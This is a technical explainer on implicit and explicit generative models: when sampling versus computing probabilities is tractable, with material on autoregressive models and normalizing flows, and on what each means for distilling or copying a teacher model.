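# Implicit and explicit generative models: which can produce samples, which can compute probabilities, and what this means for copying them

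## Drawing samples and computing probabilities

A generative model is a probability distribution over items, such as sentences, photographs or recordings, that a computer has estimated from examples. The distribution assigns a probability to each possible item. A good model of English assigns a much higher probability to an ordinary sentence than to the same words in scrambled order. For continuous data such as sound pressure, any single exact value has probability zero, so the model uses a probability density instead. When a product uses a generative model to write, draw or speak, each output is a random sample from a distribution.

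Sampling from a distribution produces a new item at random, with the frequencies that the distribution specifies. Evaluation returns the probability or density of an existing item, which statisticians call the item's likelihood under the model. Researchers use likelihoods to compare two models on the same data, to train a model by raising the probability of its training examples, and to compress files. For a loaded die, the two operations are equally easy because a table of six numbers is enough for both. A neural network that produces images of a million pixels has no such table. Depending on the network's design, sampling may take a fraction of a second while evaluation is infeasible, or both may be fast, or both slow.

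The difference matters when someone copies a model by training a second one to imitate it. Machine-learning researchers call the original the teacher and the copy the student. The choice of training method depends on whether the copier can draw samples from the teacher, compute probabilities with it, or both. The student may have an ability that the teacher lacks, or lack one that the teacher has.

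### Generators and evaluators

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994), a paper in theoretical computer science, formally defines the two operations for distributions over strings of n bits, which can represent any digital file. A generator is a circuit that takes truly random bits as input and returns each n-bit string with exactly its probability under the target distribution D. An evaluator is a circuit that takes an n-bit string y and returns its probability, D(y). Both circuits must be of polynomial size, meaning that their size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

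The size condition matters because a person with unlimited computing time could turn either circuit into the other, as Tewari explains in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025). They could compute the probability of y with a generator by running it on every possible string of random bits and counting the share that produces y. They could sample with an evaluator by tabulating the probability of every string and drawing from the table. With 300 random bits, the first method takes 2^300 runs, about 2 × 10^90.

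A small case shows where the trouble starts. Toss three fair coins a, b and c, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and output two bits:

y1 = a OR b
y2 = b OR c

An OR is 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1. Sampling the pair (a OR b, b OR c) takes only three coin tosses. Computing the probability of the output (1,1) takes more thought, because it requires counting the coin settings that make both bits 1. If b is 1, a and c can take any values, which gives four settings. If b is 0, a and c must both be 1, which gives one more. Five of the eight settings work, so the probability is 5/8. Multiplying the bits' individual probabilities of 3/4 would give the wrong answer, because both bits depend on b. The other three outputs have probability 1/8 each.

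Eight settings are easy to list by hand, but each additional coin doubles the number. Shortcuts exist for some simple patterns, including long chains in which each coin is connected only to its neighbours. Nobody has a general shortcut for gates that share coins in more complicated patterns, and there is good reason to think that none exists. Kearns and colleagues proved that evaluation is #P-hard for circuits in which each output is the OR of at most three random bits. #P (read "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle, where any single solution can be checked quickly. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Computer scientists do not expect to find fast methods for #P-hard problems, which are at least as hard as the better-known NP problems, where the task is only to decide whether a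 solution exists.

The proof generalizes the counting in the example. The condition (a OR b) AND (b OR c) is a monotone 2-CNF formula, a list of two-variable clauses without negations that must all hold. Leslie Valiant had shown in 1979 that counting the solutions of such formulas is among the hardest problems in #P. For each number of variables, Kearns and colleagues built one fixed circuit that encodes the counting problem for every formula of this type. The circuit has a random bit for each variable and a random switch for each pair of variables. For each pair, one output is the switch itself and another is the OR of the switch and the two variables. The count comes from the probability that all the ORs are 1 while the switches are 0 for the pairs in the formula and 1 for all other pairs. A switch at 1 makes its OR 1 whatever the variables are, which removes the clause, while a switch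 at 0 leaves the clause in force. The probability is therefore the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, halved once for each switch. For the formula above, with three variables and three pairs, it is 5/8 × 1/8 = 5/64, and multiplying by 64 gives the number of solutions, 5.

### Learning either one from samples

So far we have assumed that the circuit itself is available, but a learner sees only its outputs. In the 1994 model, the learner can request draws from the unknown distribution D, one per unit of time, and must with high probability return a circuit whose distribution is close to D. Its running time must be polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of failure. D is learnable with a generator or with an evaluator, depending on which kind of circuit the learner returns.

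"Close" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all items x. With logarithms in base 2, this is the number of extra bits per item that one pays for compressing draws from P with a code designed for Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For n-bit strings a student that guesses uniformly at random has a divergence of at most n bits from any teacher, which makes n a natural mark for having learned nothing.

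The KL divergence between the teacher's distribution, T, and the student's, S, depends on their order. The forward divergence, KL(T, S), averages log T(x) − log S(x) over items that the teacher produces. The reverse divergence, KL(S, T), averages log S(x) − log T(x) over items that the student produces. Kearns and colleagues used the forward direction for both kinds of learning.

With the coin example as the teacher, a student that always outputs (1,1) has a reverse divergence of only log2(8/5), or 0.68 bits, because the teacher often produces that output too. Its forward divergence is infinite because it gives probability zero to (0,0), which the teacher outputs an eighth of the time. A student that matches the frequency of each bit but treats the bits as independent has a divergence of about 0.07 bits in either direction.

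The pattern holds well beyond coins. When a student has too little capacity to match its teacher everywhere, the direction of the divergence determines where the match is poor. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Li and Malik, 2018) states that minimizing the forward divergence leads to a broad distribution that spreads across the main clusters of the data, whereas minimizing the reverse divergence leads to a narrow distribution around a few of them. The paper adds that if a fixed set of examples is treated as the target distribution, the reverse divergence, unlike the forward one, forces the student to give zero probability to every item outside the set, which rules out generalization.

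The main positive result of 1994 is that a learner can recover the OR-gate distributions exactly, with a divergence of zero, as generators. The running time is polynomial in the number of output bits but grows steeply with the number of inputs per gate. In the example, y1 and y2 are each 0 a quarter of the time. An OR of k fair coins is 0 with probability 1/2^k, so each gate must have two inputs. Both bits are 0 together an eighth of the time, so the two gates use three different coins between them and must share one. This gives the learner the whole wiring diagram. For larger circuits, the algorithm rebuilds one gate after another from such overlaps.

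This learner knows everything about the teacher, including every connection, but still has no practical way to compute the probability of an output. A better copying method would not help, because the teacher's owner has no practical way to do so either.

The same paper gives a second construction, in which the teacher can compute probabilities but the student, as far as is known, can only draw samples. The teacher picks two secret primes and publishes their product N. Each output consists of N and a number y, which is a perfect square modulo N with some fixed probability r. Anyone who knows the primes can tell squares from non-squares, and so can compute the probability of an output. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible without the primes. The student can still sample well by storing a large batch of the teacher's outputs, picking one at random and multiplying its y by a fresh random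 square, which gives a new number of the same kind. The proportion of squares among the student's outputs is close to r, although the student cannot tell whether any single output is a square. Kearns and colleagues call the class artificial, and they conjecture that any efficient student must store a large sample.

A circuit's simplicity does not predict how hard these tasks are. If parity gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1, replace the OR gates, both tasks become easy. One can then learn both an exact generator and an exact evaluator for the distribution. Each output bit is either an independent fair coin toss or determined by the earlier bits, so a string that satisfies these fixed relations has probability 1/2^m, where m is the number of tosses, and any other string has probability zero.

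Computing probabilities can also be easier than drawing samples. In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor showed that there is a class of distributions for which one can learn an evaluator, which computes the probability of a given output, but finding even an approximate generator, which draws samples, is infeasible.

Recent work has brought this reverse gap closer to models that people use. Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, studied a standard family from statistical physics in which many units take the value +1 or −1 and a short formula, built from pairwise interactions, gives the relative probability of each configuration. They embedded the checking procedure of a digital signature scheme in those interactions. Checking a signature is quick, but sampling a fresh configuration amounts to forging one. If a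 standard cryptographic problem (computational Diffie–Hellman) is as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient algorithm can learn to produce fresh typical samples reliably, even when it receives the model's exact parameters and a large set of genuine samples. It instead returns slightly altered training examples or configurations that the true model would almost never produce. These hard cases were constructed deliberately, so they do not show how often trained networks behave this way, but they do show that having a model's parameters is not always enough to sample from it efficiently.

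The 1994 distinction is still used, mostly under the newer name "learning to sample". For instance, *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) requires algorithms to return a sampler because evaluating a density and drawing samples from it are not computationally equivalent in general.

### Prescribed and implicit models

In statistics, Diggle and Gratton (1984) drew a related distinction between prescribed and implicit models. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) brought these terms into the study of neural generators in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*. A prescribed model, which machine-learning researchers more often call explicit, specifies a formula for the probability or density of the data. An implicit model specifies a random procedure that produces data. Simulators in climate science, population genetics and ecology are implicit models because scientists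 know the mechanism and can program it, but the program defines the distribution of the results only indirectly.

The usual neural version draws a vector of random noise and passes it through a network. This defines a distribution over the outputs, but computing a density requires finding all the noise vectors that lead to a given region of outputs and adding up their probability. Li and Malik point out that those vectors may lie in exponentially many separate regions of the noise space. The coin circuit is a small example of the same difficulty, since its procedure takes one line but finding its probabilities requires counting.

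The terms "explicit" and "implicit" describe how somebody wrote a model down. They are not equivalent to "has an evaluator" and "has only a generator", which depend on what a computer can do with the model using a reasonable amount of computation. Many explicit models give a formula only for an unnormalized weight w(x), which says how probable x is relative to other items. The probability of x is w(x)/Z, where the normalizing constant Z is the sum of the weights of all possible items. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that sum has 2^784 terms, roughly 10^236. Comparing the probabilities of two images is easy, since Z cancels in the ratio, but the probability of either one stays unknown. Li and Malik cite Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network, as explicit models with this problem. Sampling from them can also be hard, so an explicit model may lack both a practical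 evaluator and a practical generator.

Some models can both draw samples and compute probabilities. A text generator that chooses one word after another has a simple procedure for sampling a text and a formula for the probability of a whole text, and both use the same network.

### What a copier can reach

The abilities of a model on paper are only part of what decides a copying attempt. Three questions need separate answers:

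- What do the teacher's weights allow? The weights are the numerical parameters that training has fixed, and whoever holds them can run any computation that the model supports.
- What does the interface return? A company that offers a model as a service decides what its users see, and it may hand out much less than its own engineers can compute.
- What can the student do? This depends on the kind of model the copier chooses to train, which need not be the teacher's kind.

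The teacher's weights, the service that runs the teacher, and the student can differ in any combination in whether they provide samples or probabilities. The weights of a text generator may give the exact probability of every sentence while the service returns only text. A student of the same kind trained on that text can also compute a probability for any sentence, but it matches the teacher's only as far as the copy is accurate. A student can also gain an ability the teacher lacks. If the copier trains a model with an exact density formula on images from a generator that has none, the student can compute the density of an image. In the secret primes example, the student instead lost an ability that the teacher had.

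As for the copier's view of the teacher, four levels of access cover most practical cases.

- Published samples. The copier has a fixed collection of outputs, perhaps from a dataset or from the open web, and cannot ask for more. This is somewhat worse than the draws in the 1994 model, because people tend to publish the outputs they like, and a hand-picked collection no longer follows the model's distribution.
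- Samples for chosen prompts. The copier writes a prompt, such as a question or the description of a picture, and receives a draw from the distribution that the model gives for that prompt. Repeating the prompt reveals how often each short answer comes up. It says little about long outputs, since a text with a probability of 2^−100 would appear about once in 10^30 draws.
- Probabilities of chosen items. The copier submits an item and receives its probability, exactly or within a known margin. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, in *Learning from satisfying assignments*, give the approximate version a precise form: the returned value may be off by a factor of at most 1 + β, for some small β.
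- The weights. The copier can run the teacher privately, inspect its internal calculations and change it. Costs that the model imposes on its owner remain.

Each level in this list usually includes the ones before it, but in theory it doesn't have to. An interface could return probabilities but no samples. In the Ising models of Risteski and Vuong, someone with every parameter and a set of samples still cannot produce new ones.

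The student's abilities matter for checking a copy as well as for using it. De and colleagues describe a procedure that picks a good copy from N candidates, provided at least one is close to the original. The procedure needs only samples from the original, and the number required grows with the logarithm of N, so a thousand candidates don't require many more samples than a hundred. It needs both samples and approximate probabilities from each candidate, so a copier whose candidates can only generate samples must use a different test.

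Most of the generators that people copy belong to one of five families. Tewari compares four of them by whether they can draw samples, compute probabilities or do both, and also covers variational autoencoders, which sample easily but give only a lower bound on the likelihood. In the fifth family, energy-based models, designers can choose almost any formula for the unnormalized density. In *LED*, Ben-Dov, Gupta and colleagues (2022) say the drawback is that sampling and likelihood estimation are both inefficient. The table assumes access to the weights and measures computation in network evaluations, each of which is a single forward pass of the neural network.

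| Family | Drawing a sample | Probability or density of a given item |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive models | Exact, but one element after another, so long items take many network evaluations | Exact |
| Normalizing flows | Exact, usually in one network evaluation | Exact |
| Generative adversarial networks (GANs) | Exact, in one network evaluation | No usable formula |
| Energy-based models | Approximate and slow | Only up to an unknown normalizing constant |
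| Diffusion and flow-matching models | Approximate, in a few to hundreds of network evaluations | A bound or a numerical estimate, at a high cost |

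## Autoregressive models and normalizing flows: exact probabilities

Autoregressive models and normalizing flows are the two families in the table that can compute an exact probability or density for any item. An autoregressive model produces an item one element at a time, and nearly all large language models work this way. A normalizing flow turns random noise into data through a series of reversible steps.

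### The chain rule

One can write the probability of any sequence as a product of conditional probabilities:

p(x1, x2, …, xT) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · … · p(xT | x1, …, xT−1)

This identity is the chain rule of probability. In an autoregressive model, a neural network computes the factors. It takes the elements so far as input and returns a probability for every possible next element.

The coin example fits this form. The first bit, a OR b, is 1 with probability 3/4. The second bit is 1 with probability 5/6 if the first bit is 1, and with probability 1/2 if it is 0. The probability of (1,1) is therefore 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8, the same answer as before, without counting over eight coin settings. Storing the three numbers 3/4, 5/6 and 1/2 is enough for both an evaluator and a generator. The generator draws the first bit, then draws the second with the matching probability. For larger OR circuits,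 where evaluation is #P-hard in general, at least some of the conditional probabilities must be hard to compute.

In text, the elements are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "cat" 0.02 after "The", "slept" 0.05 after "The cat", and an end marker 0.2 after "The cat slept". Multiplying these gives the whole text a probability of 0.00002, or a log-likelihood of about −15.6 bits. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product for a page of text is too small to store as an ordinary number.

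Evaluating a text is much faster than sampling one of the same length, although both use the same network. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, processes all positions of its input at once. A causal mask hides later tokens from each position, so the prediction for token 500 depends only on the first 499. Given a finished text of 1,000 tokens, a single pass returns all 1,000 conditional distributions, and we can look up each token's probability in them. Sampling a new text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive passes, because each token must be chosen before the network can compute the distribution of the next. Reusing stored results for earlier tokens keeps the total arithmetic modest, but the passes cannot run in parallel. The survey *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) calls sequential sampling the principal limitation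 of autoregressive models, especially for images and raw audio, where one item can have many thousands of elements.

### What "exact" leaves out

An autoregressive language model computes the exact probability of a sequence of tokens, but a text can usually be split into tokens in many ways. If the vocabulary contains the right fragments, "cat" can be a single token, "c" followed by "at", "ca" followed by "t", or three separate letters. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits, whose number grows exponentially with the text's length. In practice, people report only the probability of the split their tokenizer produces, which is always the same for a given text. This is a lower bound on the probability of the text, because the other splits can only add to the sum.

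*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argued for estimating the full sum. Computing it exactly is infeasible in general. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that the problem is #P-hard by matching the possible splits of a string to the solutions of a Boolean formula, the same kind of counting that made the OR circuits hard. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the sum by drawing splits at random and weighting them. In most cases the log-likelihood changed by no more than 0.5%, though the gap was larger for data with long, complex words. For a text with a log-likelihood of −1,000 bits, 0.5% is 5 bits, or a factor of 32 in probability. That is a large difference for a single text, but it affects a comparison of two models only when they are already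 very close.

For pictures and sound, the gap between tokens and data is wider. Many image generators first compress a picture into a grid of entries from a finite codebook. The autoregressive model learns the distribution of these entries, and a separate decoder turns them back into pixels. The model therefore computes the exact probability of the grid, not of the picture. A photograph from a camera almost never matches any decoder output pixel for pixel, so the system as a whole gives it probability zero, even if its compressed grid is quite probable. The same applies to sound decoded from audio tokens. A model can avoid the problem by predicting raw pixel values one after another, as early systems such as PixelCNN did, but a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels then becomes a sequence of 12,288 numbers. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that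 codebooks lose detail, while pixel sequences are so long that both training and sampling become slow.

Even when a model gives an exact probability for every whole text, many other simple probabilities take a lot of computation to calculate exactly. The probability that a reply contains the word "sorry" is a sum over all replies that contain it. Finding the probability of a first word given the last one also requires summing over many texts, because the network only predicts forwards. Sampling can estimate these probabilities. With 10,000 samples, the estimate for a property that holds for 1% of outputs has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. A property with a probability of one in a billion would most likely never appear in the samples.

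*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) examines what is lost in making these models easy to sample and evaluate. It constructs a distribution over strings that each consist of a Boolean formula followed by an assignment of its variables that makes the formula true. A valid string of n symbols has weight (1/3)^(n+1), and any other string has weight zero. A given string can be checked quickly by plugging the values into the formula. An autoregressive model, however, has to assign a probability to the first value right after the end of the formula. Getting that probability right requires determining whether any solution begins with that value, which is as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution at all, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Under the common assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly, the network's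 size would have to grow faster than any power of the string length, however much data and computation went into training. A similar construction shows that even approximating the next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

The order of the elements affects how hard they are for an autoregressive model to generate. For example, suppose a program picks two large primes and prints their product, followed by the primes themselves. Sampling is easy for the program because it picks the primes first, but an autoregressive model that has just printed the product would have to factor it. If the primes come first, the model only has to multiply them. The forum post *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* develops this kind of argument from the assumption that factoring such products is hard on average.

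Lin and colleagues list three ways around the limit, each with a drawback. Energy-based models can score whole strings quickly, up to a normalizing constant, but cannot sample efficiently. Lookup models store precomputed answers and can become exponentially large. Latent-variable models first generate hidden intermediate symbols, which keeps sampling easy but makes the probability of the visible text a sum over all the hidden sequences the model could have generated. Language models with hidden reasoning have this structure. The theorems imply that an autoregressive student cannot match some teachers of other kinds, even with unlimited samples. However, they concern specially built distributions and strings of growing length, so they do not show that a particular network fails on a particular formula.

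### Decoding settings

A service often samples its texts from a different distribution than the one its network computes, most commonly because of temperature. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens completely.

A model might produce A as its first token with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, and B has only one. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares the probabilities. The first-token weights become 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so B's probability falls to 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. The ten continuations of A remain equally likely.

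Squaring the probabilities of whole sequences instead gives a different result. Each of the ten sequences that begin with A has a probability of 0.06 and a squared weight of 0.0036, for a total of 0.036. The single B sequence still has a weight of 0.16, so its probability after normalizing is 0.16/0.196, or 0.82. The same exponent therefore makes B less likely than in the original model when applied token by token, but about twice as likely when applied to whole sequences. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two methods generally give different distributions. Sharpening whole sequences favours first tokens with a few very probable continuations, whereas applying low temperature token by token favours first tokens with many improbable continuations.

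The token-by-token sampler still has an exact probability for every text. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, it is

r(x) = p(x)^(1/τ) / [Z1 · Z2 · … · ZT],

where Zt is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the next-token probabilities at step t raised to the power 1/τ. The network returns these probabilities anyway, so the extra work is small. In the example, Z1 is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. After B the second sum is 1, which gives 0.16/0.52 = 0.31 again. After A it is ten times 0.01, or 0.1, so each A sequence has a probability of 0.0036/(0.52 × 0.1), or 0.069. Anyone with the weights and the settings can do this calculation.

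Sharpening whole sequences leaves only one normalizing constant, but it is a sum over all possible texts, so an explicit model with easy probabilities becomes one with unnormalized weights. Sampling also becomes hard. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines one method, Power-SMC, which extends a fixed number of partial texts together and returns a text that only approximately follows the target distribution.

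A copier who collects a service's texts therefore copies r, not p. In the example, a student trained at temperature 0.5 learns a probability of 0.31 for B, although the teacher's network computes 0.4. A copier who knows the temperature can reverse its effect by taking the square roots of the student's next-token probabilities and rescaling, which recovers 0.6 and 0.4. No such correction works for tokens the service cut off, because they never appear in the data.

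### Changing variables

Normalizing flows compute densities for continuous data by tracking how much each step stretches or squeezes space. Suppose z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, whose density at 0 is about 0.40, and let x = 3 + 2z. The transformation spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density of x at 3 is about 0.20.

With many dimensions, a network f maps a data item x to a noise vector f(x) of the same size. In the form that Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, the density is

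log p(x) = log p0(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Here p0 is the density of the noise, usually a standard normal distribution, and J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands a tiny volume around x. Training increases this sum for the examples in the dataset. The first term pulls the examples towards the centre of the noise distribution, while the second keeps f from squashing them together. To produce a sample, one draws noise from p0 and applies the inverse of f.

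The formula is only useful if the determinant can be computed quickly. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions, so a general Jacobian has about 150 million entries, and standard methods need on the order of 10^12 operations to compute its determinant. Training would repeat this for every image at every step. Designers of flows therefore choose layers with triangular Jacobians, in which all entries on one side of the diagonal are zero and the determinant is the product of the 12,288 diagonal entries.

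The affine coupling layer is a simple way to get one. It leaves one part of the data unchanged and uses that part to decide how to shift and scale the rest. In two dimensions, a layer might generate data as

x1 = z1
x2 = μ(z1) + σ(z1) · z2,

where μ and σ are neural networks and σ is always positive. Suppose that for an input of 1 they return μ = 3 and σ = 2. The noise vector (1, 0.5) then becomes the data point (1, 4). To evaluate (1, 4), one feeds x1 = 1 into the same two networks, gets 3 and 2 again, and recovers z2 = (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. The noise density at (1, 0.5) is about 0.085. The Jacobian from data to noise is

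1   0
c   1/2

with a determinant of 1/2, so the density at (1, 4) is about 0.043. The entry c depends on the derivatives of μ and σ, but it does not enter the determinant. This is why the two networks can be as complicated as the designer likes. Nobody ever has to run them backwards.

A single coupling layer leaves x1 unchanged, so designers stack many layers and vary which part stays fixed. The log-determinant of the whole stack is the sum of the layers' log-determinants. Sampling and computing a density each take one pass through the stack.

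### Masked and inverse autoregressive flows

An autoregressive flow extends the idea to one dimension at a time. In a masked autoregressive flow, the shift and scale for each dimension depend on all the earlier data values:

zd = (xd − μ(x1, …, xd−1)) / σ(x1, …, xd−1).

The Jacobian is triangular, so its log-determinant is minus the sum of the logarithms of the scales. All the values of a given data item are known, so a network with a causal mask computes every shift and scale in one pass. Sampling has to go in order, as in a language model, because each new value depends on the ones before it.

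An inverse autoregressive flow makes the shifts and scales depend on the earlier noise values instead:

xd = μ(z1, …, zd−1) + σ(z1, …, zd−1) · zd.

An inverse autoregressive flow draws all its noise at the start, so it can produce a whole item in one pass. Computing the density of an item it didn't generate is slow, because it must recover the noise values one at a time, in order. For a second of sound with 16,000 values, a single layer needs one pass to sample and 16,000 to evaluate. A masked autoregressive flow has the opposite counts. Both kinds give exact densities, so the designer can choose between them based on which operation needs to be fast.

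The inverse kind can compute densities without extra work only for its own samples, because the noise that produced them is already available. A student of this type can therefore quickly compute its term in the reverse KL divergence, which is an average over the student's own samples. The speech generator Parallel WaveNet relied on this.

### The revival of flows for images

Interest in normalizing flows declined around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion and transformer-based models produced better pictures, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). Zhai and colleagues at Apple revived it with TarFlow, which cuts an image into small patches and treats them as a sequence. Each block of the flow is a masked autoregressive flow that uses a transformer to compute the shifts and scales, and successive blocks process the patches in opposite directions.

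The model needs several stacked blocks because, with only one, each patch follows a bell curve given the earlier patches, so the model cannot represent a choice between two very different continuations. In the TarFlow experiments, a one-block model did no better than random guessing. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that three or more blocks with alternating directions can approximate any continuous density, given large enough networks. Autoregressive blocks also did better than coupling layers in a direct comparison with similar training compute, scoring 5.7 against 20.4 on FID, a measure of image error explained below.

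Researchers compare image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. Lower is better, and a model that gave all 256 possible pixel values equal probability would score 8. On photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, TarFlow scored 2.99. The earlier flows Glow and Flow++ scored 3.81 and 3.69, and the best previous result in the comparison, from a diffusion-type model, was 3.20. Each image has 12,288 values, so the improvement from 3.20 to 2.99 is about 2,600 bits per image.

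These figures involve a conversion from densities to probabilities. Pixel values are whole numbers, and a continuous model could reach unlimited density by placing ever narrower spikes on them. To prevent this, researchers add uniform noise to each pixel, as wide as the gap between two neighbouring values. The probability of the original image is then the integral of the density over the small cube that the noise covers. Averaging the log-density over the noise gives a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, so the model computes the density of the noisy image exactly but only bounds the probability of the original.

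Zhai and colleagues found that the noise that suits likelihoods ruins samples. A TarFlow trained with this narrow uniform noise had constant numerical problems during sampling and did not produce sensible pictures. For good samples they trained separate models with stronger, normally distributed noise, of a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about six of 256 brightness levels. A model trained on noisy pictures also generates noisy pictures, so they added a cleaning step:

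clean image = y + s² · ∇ log p(y),

where y is the noisy sample, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and ∇ log p(y) is the score function, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the data. A flow can compute this gradient directly because it has a formula for the density.

The cleaned pictures had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 2.66 at 64 by 64 pixels. FID compares the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and lower values mean that the two sets are closer. The strong GAN in the comparison scored 4.06 and the best diffusion model 1.55. TarFlow's two headline results, 2.99 bits and an FID of 2.66, come from different models, and the model with the 2.66 FID does not give the density of its cleaned pictures. Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flow Maps* that the change-of-variables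 formula does not cover the cleaning step, so the flow gives exact likelihoods only for noisy images.

Good FID values also depend on guidance, a setting that moves each prediction for the requested category further from the prediction without a category. Guidance makes pictures more typical and less varied. In one TarFlow experiment, it lowered the FID from 25.3 to 5.7. Like temperature, guidance changes the distribution, but probabilities can still be computed because the adjusted shifts and scales depend only on earlier patches.

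STARFlow applied the flow to the compressed output of an autoencoder instead of to pixels. An autoencoder is a pair of networks that encode a picture as a smaller array of numbers and decode it again. Here, a 256 by 256 pixel image becomes a 32 by 32 grid. Gu and colleagues put most of the network's capacity into one deep block and added a few shallow ones. The FID for 256 by 256 images fell to 2.40, from 5.56 for a pixel-based TarFlow model of similar size. A larger version with 3.8 billion parameters generates pictures from text. It scored 9.1 on the COCO benchmark of captioned photographs, the same as the GAN-based GigaGAN and behind the diffusion model Imagen at 7.3.

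When a flow is used with an autoencoder, its density applies to the compressed array. For the pixels, the theory gives only a lower bound, which combines the flow's density with a probability from the decoder. Gu and colleagues trained STARFlow's decoder with a mixture of pixel differences, perceptual similarity and an adversarial loss. This mixture does not define a probability, so the training does not supply a usable number for the decoder's part of the bound.

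Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to pixels and examined the choice of noise more closely. With little noise, the pictures had rich texture but poor overall structure. With a lot of noise, the structure improved, but denoising in a single step left blur. They trained one flow for a whole range of noise levels, used it to generate a very noisy picture, and then removed the noise in five to ten small steps, much as a diffusion model does. This lowered the FID to 1.68 at 64 by 64 pixels. Some failures remained at 256 by 256, including completely black backgrounds, and they still expect a gap to the best models. Their network can compute a density for nearly clean images, but the final pictures come from the denoising steps and do not follow that density exactly.

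Other groups have extended the approach. *SimFlow* (2025) trains the autoencoder and the flow together from scratch. Apple's STARFlow-V generates video, and *STARFlow2* (2026) joins flows to language models so one system handles both text and images.

### What invertibility costs

A flow must recover the noise from the data, so it cannot discard anything. The noise vector has as many dimensions as the data, and the model has to account for the grain in a photograph as carefully as for the object it shows. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MIMFlow* that this diverts capacity from overall structure to pixel detail. They use an encoder that receives only part of each image during training and has to infer the rest. The flow then has a simpler array to model, and a decoder handles the fine detail. MIMFlow reached an FID of 2.50 with half the usual number of tokens.

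Sampling is also slow. In *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) count 2,048 sequential steps per image for a typical TarFlow, which has 8 blocks of 256 patches. They kept a flow to turn data into noise but trained a second, unrestricted network to turn noise into data in a single pass. Excluding the decoder, this network took 2.15 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia H200 processor, compared with 129 milliseconds for the exact inverse of a flow of similar size.

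The learned inverse also made better images, with an FID of 2.39 against 6.83 for the exact inverse. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to training it to reconstruct real images rather than the flow's own samples. But most of the gain came from using a loss that compares images through the features of recognition networks. With a plain squared error, the FID was 6.79. The feature-based loss is easy to use with a one-pass generator and very difficult to use with thousands of sequential steps. FID also compares network features, so this loss may suit the measure particularly well.

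The faster system's forward flow can still compute probability densities, but they are no longer the densities of the pictures the system generates. Those pictures come from the second network, which is an implicit model.

The table gives FID values on ImageNet. "Codes" means the model works on the output of an autoencoder. The diffusion rows show the best values from the two named groups' published comparisons.

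| Model | Works on | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TarFlow | Pixels | 2.66 | 5.03 | 5.56 | Zhai and colleagues; Gu and colleagues for 256 × 256 |
| STARFlow | Codes | – | – | 2.40 | Gu and colleagues |
| TarFlow with iterative denoising | Pixels | 1.68 | 2.44 | 3.32 | Chen and colleagues |
| TarFlow with iterative denoising | Codes | – | – | 2.32 | Chen and colleagues |
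| MIMFlow | Codes | – | – | 2.50 | Chen and colleagues |
| Flow with a learned inverse | Codes | – | – | 2.39 | Lu and colleagues |
| Diffusion | Pixels | 1.55 | 1.94 | 1.38 | Chen and colleagues |
| Diffusion | Codes | – | – | 1.13 | Lu and colleagues |

Some uses require the exact density. Chemists use flows called Boltzmann generators to propose arrangements of the atoms in a molecule. They then weight each proposal by its probability under the laws of physics divided by its density under the model, so an error in the density causes an error in the result. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) adopts STARFlow's architecture for this purpose but leaves out the autoencoder, because with it the density would no longer be exact.

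Ruscio and colleagues have tried to recover exact densities for clean images as well. They train a family of invertible maps between noise levels, including one from pure noise to clean data, so sampling needs no separate denoising step outside the density formula. On two small-image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, their models produced better samples than conventionally trained flows with the same number of parameters.

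## GANs and energy-based models: missing and unnormalized probabilities

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have no usable formula for the density of an image, while energy-based models have one that lacks only its normalizing constant.

### How a GAN learns

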